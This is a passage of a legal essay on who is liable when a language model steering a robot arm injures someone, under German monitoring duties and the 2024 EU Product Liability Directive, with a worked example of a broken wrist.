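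The analogy is weaker for testing. A fairing has one shape, so Honda could have fitted one and tested the motorcycle on a track. A language model behaves differently with each adapter and standing instruction, and its supplier may replace it overnight. Whether its mistakes hurt anyone also depends largely on a fence and a scanner that the arm's maker has never seen.

A court would therefore probably expect the maker to collect accident reports, test a few popular combinations and warn customers about recurring problems. Even this is more than machinery law requires, since it does not oblige the maker of a bare arm to find out what will control it. A warning should be enough for a professional integrator, who has to assess the whole cell anyway, but it may not be enough for hobbyists who buy desktop arms, since they may not know how to act on one.

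### Should a model supplier watch the machines?

Koerber and Effer-Uhe (2006) reversed the roles in an exam case for German law students. A company has made a fairing since 1998 without trouble. In 2004 another company launches a motorcycle that becomes unstable at high speed when fitted with this fairing, and several serious accidents follow. The fairing's maker puts a warning on new units but, to save money, does nothing about those already in shops or on the road. A rider then buys one without the warning.

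The fairing became dangerous only when another company launched a new product. A model supplier could be in the same position if a popular new robot came out a year after its model did. Under the reasoning of the Honda decision, the fairing's maker should probably have warned shops and riders, because it knew of the danger and a notice to dealers would have cost little.

A supplier that rents out its model can warn people much more easily than the fairing's maker, because it can e-mail every customer. It can often correct the model too. But it usually doesn't know which machines its customers have connected, and there may be thousands of kinds. It would be unreasonable to make the supplier find and test them all, but not to make it react to known dangers. The December 2026 simulations in which Claude models misread rooms and handed over knives look like a concrete reason to act.

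Klinger (1998), in a thesis on extending the monitoring duty, separates the dangers an accessory poses by itself from those that arise only when it is combined with another product. This distinction suits AI models well. A model that often fails to detect people in camera images is dangerous with any machine, so the model's supplier should look for that fault whichever robots its customers own. If only one brand of arm misinterprets the units in the model's output, the integrator who wrote the adapter is better placed to notice.

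Someone who publishes model weights for download can't e-mail the people who have them, so a warning on the download page may be all that anyone can reasonably ask. As of early December 2026, no German court appears to have ruled on whether the Honda decision applies to an AI model.

### A model as a product or a component

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces one from 1985 and includes software in its definition of a product. Under Recital 13 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the adopted text with the legislators' explanations, software counts whether it is on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems are treated as manufacturers. Information and mere source code are not products.

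A rented language model is therefore very probably a product, although the recital mentions AI systems and not models. Downloaded weights are a harder case, because a file of numbers looks like information. But the recital includes software because it can cause damage when it runs, and so can weights.

The model can also be a component of the robot cell. Components include related services, which are digital services a product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals' examples include a voice assistant that lets people control products by spoken command. A model that turns typed orders into gripper positions is similar.

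Article 8 lets an injured person claim from several companies:

- the manufacturer of the defective product, which also answers for defective components that it built in or agreed to;
- the manufacturer of such a component, if the component made the whole product defective;
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service;
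- if a manufacturer is outside the EU, also its importer and its authorised representative in the EU.

The last point could matter for American and Chinese model suppliers. The AI Act requires most non-EU suppliers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and that representative could face claims for a defective model.

### When a manufacturer is in control

A manufacturer controls a component if it connects the component itself or consents to someone else doing so. According to recital 18, it does not consent merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. In the Honda decision, by contrast, brackets and recommendations were reasons to impose a duty to check. The maker of a robot arm with an open interface may therefore have to monitor and warn under German fault law, but it isn't strictly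 liable for a faulty model that a customer connects.

The arm's manufacturer can still be liable for the arm. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects on the arm of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An arm that lets any connected program switch off its speed limit may be defective for that reason, regardless of which model switches it off.

A manufacturer's control also continues after the sale for as long as it can supply updates. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary one and didn't may have to pay for the resulting damage.

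If an integrator builds a rented model into its product and agrees that the supplier may replace the model at any time, it has arguably consented to each new version, including versions it has never tested. It would be safer for the integrator to insist on a fixed version in the contract.

### Foreseeable use

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The declared purpose is only one factor. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which according to recital 31 includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A supplier that never mentions robots may avoid several duties under product-safety law, but the omission gives it much less protection against a liability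 claim.

Recital 32 also covers products that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The dispute in machinery law about whether a model with frozen weights is self-evolving matters less here, because the directive does not depend on that term and courts must consider all the circumstances.

It is unclear whether one wrong answer makes a general-purpose model defective. Every current model sometimes misreads a picture, and releasing a better model does not by itself prove that an older one was defective. A court might say that nobody is entitled to expect perfect vision from a model sold for general use. The court would find this harder to say if the supplier had advertised the model's skill with robots.

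### Evidence and defences

The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once they have presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by people who aren't parties to the case, so a claimant who sues only the integrator may not get the model supplier's logs, which is a practical reason to sue both.

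Courts must presume a defect in any of these situations, although the defendant can rebut the presumption:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes a machine without the logging that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
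- The case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule is particularly well suited to claims about neural networks. It can also help claimants establish causation, and they don't have to explain how the AI works, or even why that makes proof difficult.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the company had it. After the published tests of 2026, this defence seems very unlikely to succeed for a model that misreads a scene.

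Article 11(1)(f) gives the maker of a component its own defence. The maker isn't liable if the defect in the finished product is due to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This defence resembles the American component-parts doctrine, but the directive clearly puts the burden of proof on the component's maker.

### One day's difference, and late national laws

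The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old one to products sold before that date, so neither would have covered products first sold on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December". The old rules still cover a robot cell from 2025 unless someone substantially modifies it.

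Member States had to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German Bundestag has since passed its act, in the week of the vote scheduled for 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had yet to send parliament a bill.

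The delay can hurt claimants, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until Austria acts, someone injured there must rely on existing national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that isn't enough, the injured person may be able to sue the state for the delay, but that would be a second, more difficult lawsuit.

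National laws will also differ somewhat, though the directive generally forbids stricter or milder rules. Finland does not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make a presumption easier to obtain. It adds that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

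### One broken wrist, three ways

Suppose a visitor stops beside a robot arm that packs pump parts. The model misidentifies the visitor's grey sleeve as a pump housing and returns a position on the visitor's forearm. Nothing independent of the model stops the robot arm, which breaks the visitor's wrist. The treatment, lost wages and pain come to €60,000. All the products involved are new enough for the directive to apply, and the Member State has transposed it.

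The table shows whom the visitor could sue under the directive if an integrator had built the cell, if the factory had added the model, or if a hobbyist had built the arm at home.

| Possible defendant | Commercial integrator | Factory added the model | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever connected the model | Yes | Yes, if the modification was substantial | No |
| Seller of the original cell | Same company | Only if the cell was already defective | None |
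| Maker of the arm or its parts | Only if these were defective | Only if the arm was defective | Only if these were defective |
| Model supplier | If the model was defective | If the model was defective | Not if it published the weights non-commercially as open-source software |

The visitor has the strongest case against **a commercial integrator**. The integrator manufactured the cell and is responsible for the model it built in, so the visitor doesn't have to find out whether the cell or the model failed. The visitor only has to show that a packing cell that grabs people standing where visitors are allowed to stand is not as safe as the public can expect. The visitor could also cite the Machinery Regulation's rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Breaking that rule would create a presumption that the cell is defective.

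The integrator can't reduce its liability by blaming the factory's tour guide, because a third party's contribution doesn't count against the injured person. The visitor's own carelessness does count, so if the visitor had stepped over a painted line and a court put a quarter of the blame on them, the integrator might owe €45,000.

The visitor can also sue the model supplier, and if both companies are liable, either may have to pay the whole sum and then seek a contribution from the other. The supplier would reply, with good reason, that the defect was the missing scanner, which was part of the cell's design. If that defence succeeds and the integrator is insolvent, the directive doesn't require anyone else to pay. Member States may set up compensation schemes but don't have to.

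**If the factory added the model itself,** the visitor must first establish whether the factory is a manufacturer. The directive treats it as one if it substantially modified the robot, and takes the definition of substantial modification from product-safety law, which for robots is the Machinery Regulation. If the model required a new scanner wired into the safety controls, the factory has the same liability and defences as the integrator in the first version. It also isn't liable if it proves that the defect was in a part the change did not affect. The ten-year limit on claims restarts after such a change.

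But if a plain mesh panel would have been enough, the change is arguably not substantial, so the factory isn't a manufacturer under the directive even though it left out the panel. Selling a cell that could be reprogrammed does not by itself mean that the original seller consented to the model. The visitor would have to argue that the cell was defective from the start because customers could be expected to connect such models, or that the model itself was defective.

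The visitor would probably find it easier to sue the factory for negligence, because it let the arm reach a place where it allowed visitors. An employee in the same position could also sue the manufacturers, but German law, like American workers' compensation law, normally bars employees from suing their employer.

**A hobbyist using openly published weights.** A hobbyist has built the arm from parts in a garage, and a friend visits. The directive's definition of manufacturer includes people who make products for their own use, but a product counts as put into service only if its first use is in the course of a commercial activity, so the hobbyist is not strictly liable. Under machinery law, though, the same person would need a technical file. A hobbyist who earns money from videos of the arm might find it harder to avoid strict liability.

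The friend's claim against the publisher of the weights depends on how the publisher released them. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion normally covers a university group that posts a model on a public repository. Free supply can still be commercial, so a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service arguably falls outside the exclusion. A licence that restricts what people may do with the model could also take it outside the exclusion, because the recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

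If the exclusion doesn't apply, the friend must still prove that the weights were defective and that the defect caused the injury. The publisher could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the weights, for example when someone else fine-tuned them. An integrator that sold an arm with the same weights would be liable for defects in those weights even if the publisher was not.

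The friend therefore has to rely on a negligence claim. Letting people stand within reach of an arm that only a language model can stop seems careless, and if the hobbyist has private liability insurance, the insurer may pay. But if the hobbyist had marked off the area and fitted a working emergency stop, and the friend reached in anyway, a court might find that nobody was at fault. The friend would then have no claim unless the motors or another part was defective.

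### What national fault law still covers

The directive leaves claims on other grounds to national law. Only these claims are available against people who own or operate a robot but don't make or sell it. They also cover losses that the directive excludes, such as damage to property used only for business. If the arm had smashed the factory's own conveyor, the factory would have to claim in contract or negligence. Claims under the Honda duty also remain available, because they rest on a manufacturer's failure to watch and warn.

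The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume a causal link. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over reviving such rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

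The friend in the garage therefore has to prove carelessness under ordinary national rules, without the directive's presumptions. The most useful evidence would be the camera images and the model's replies, but the hobbyist may never have saved them.
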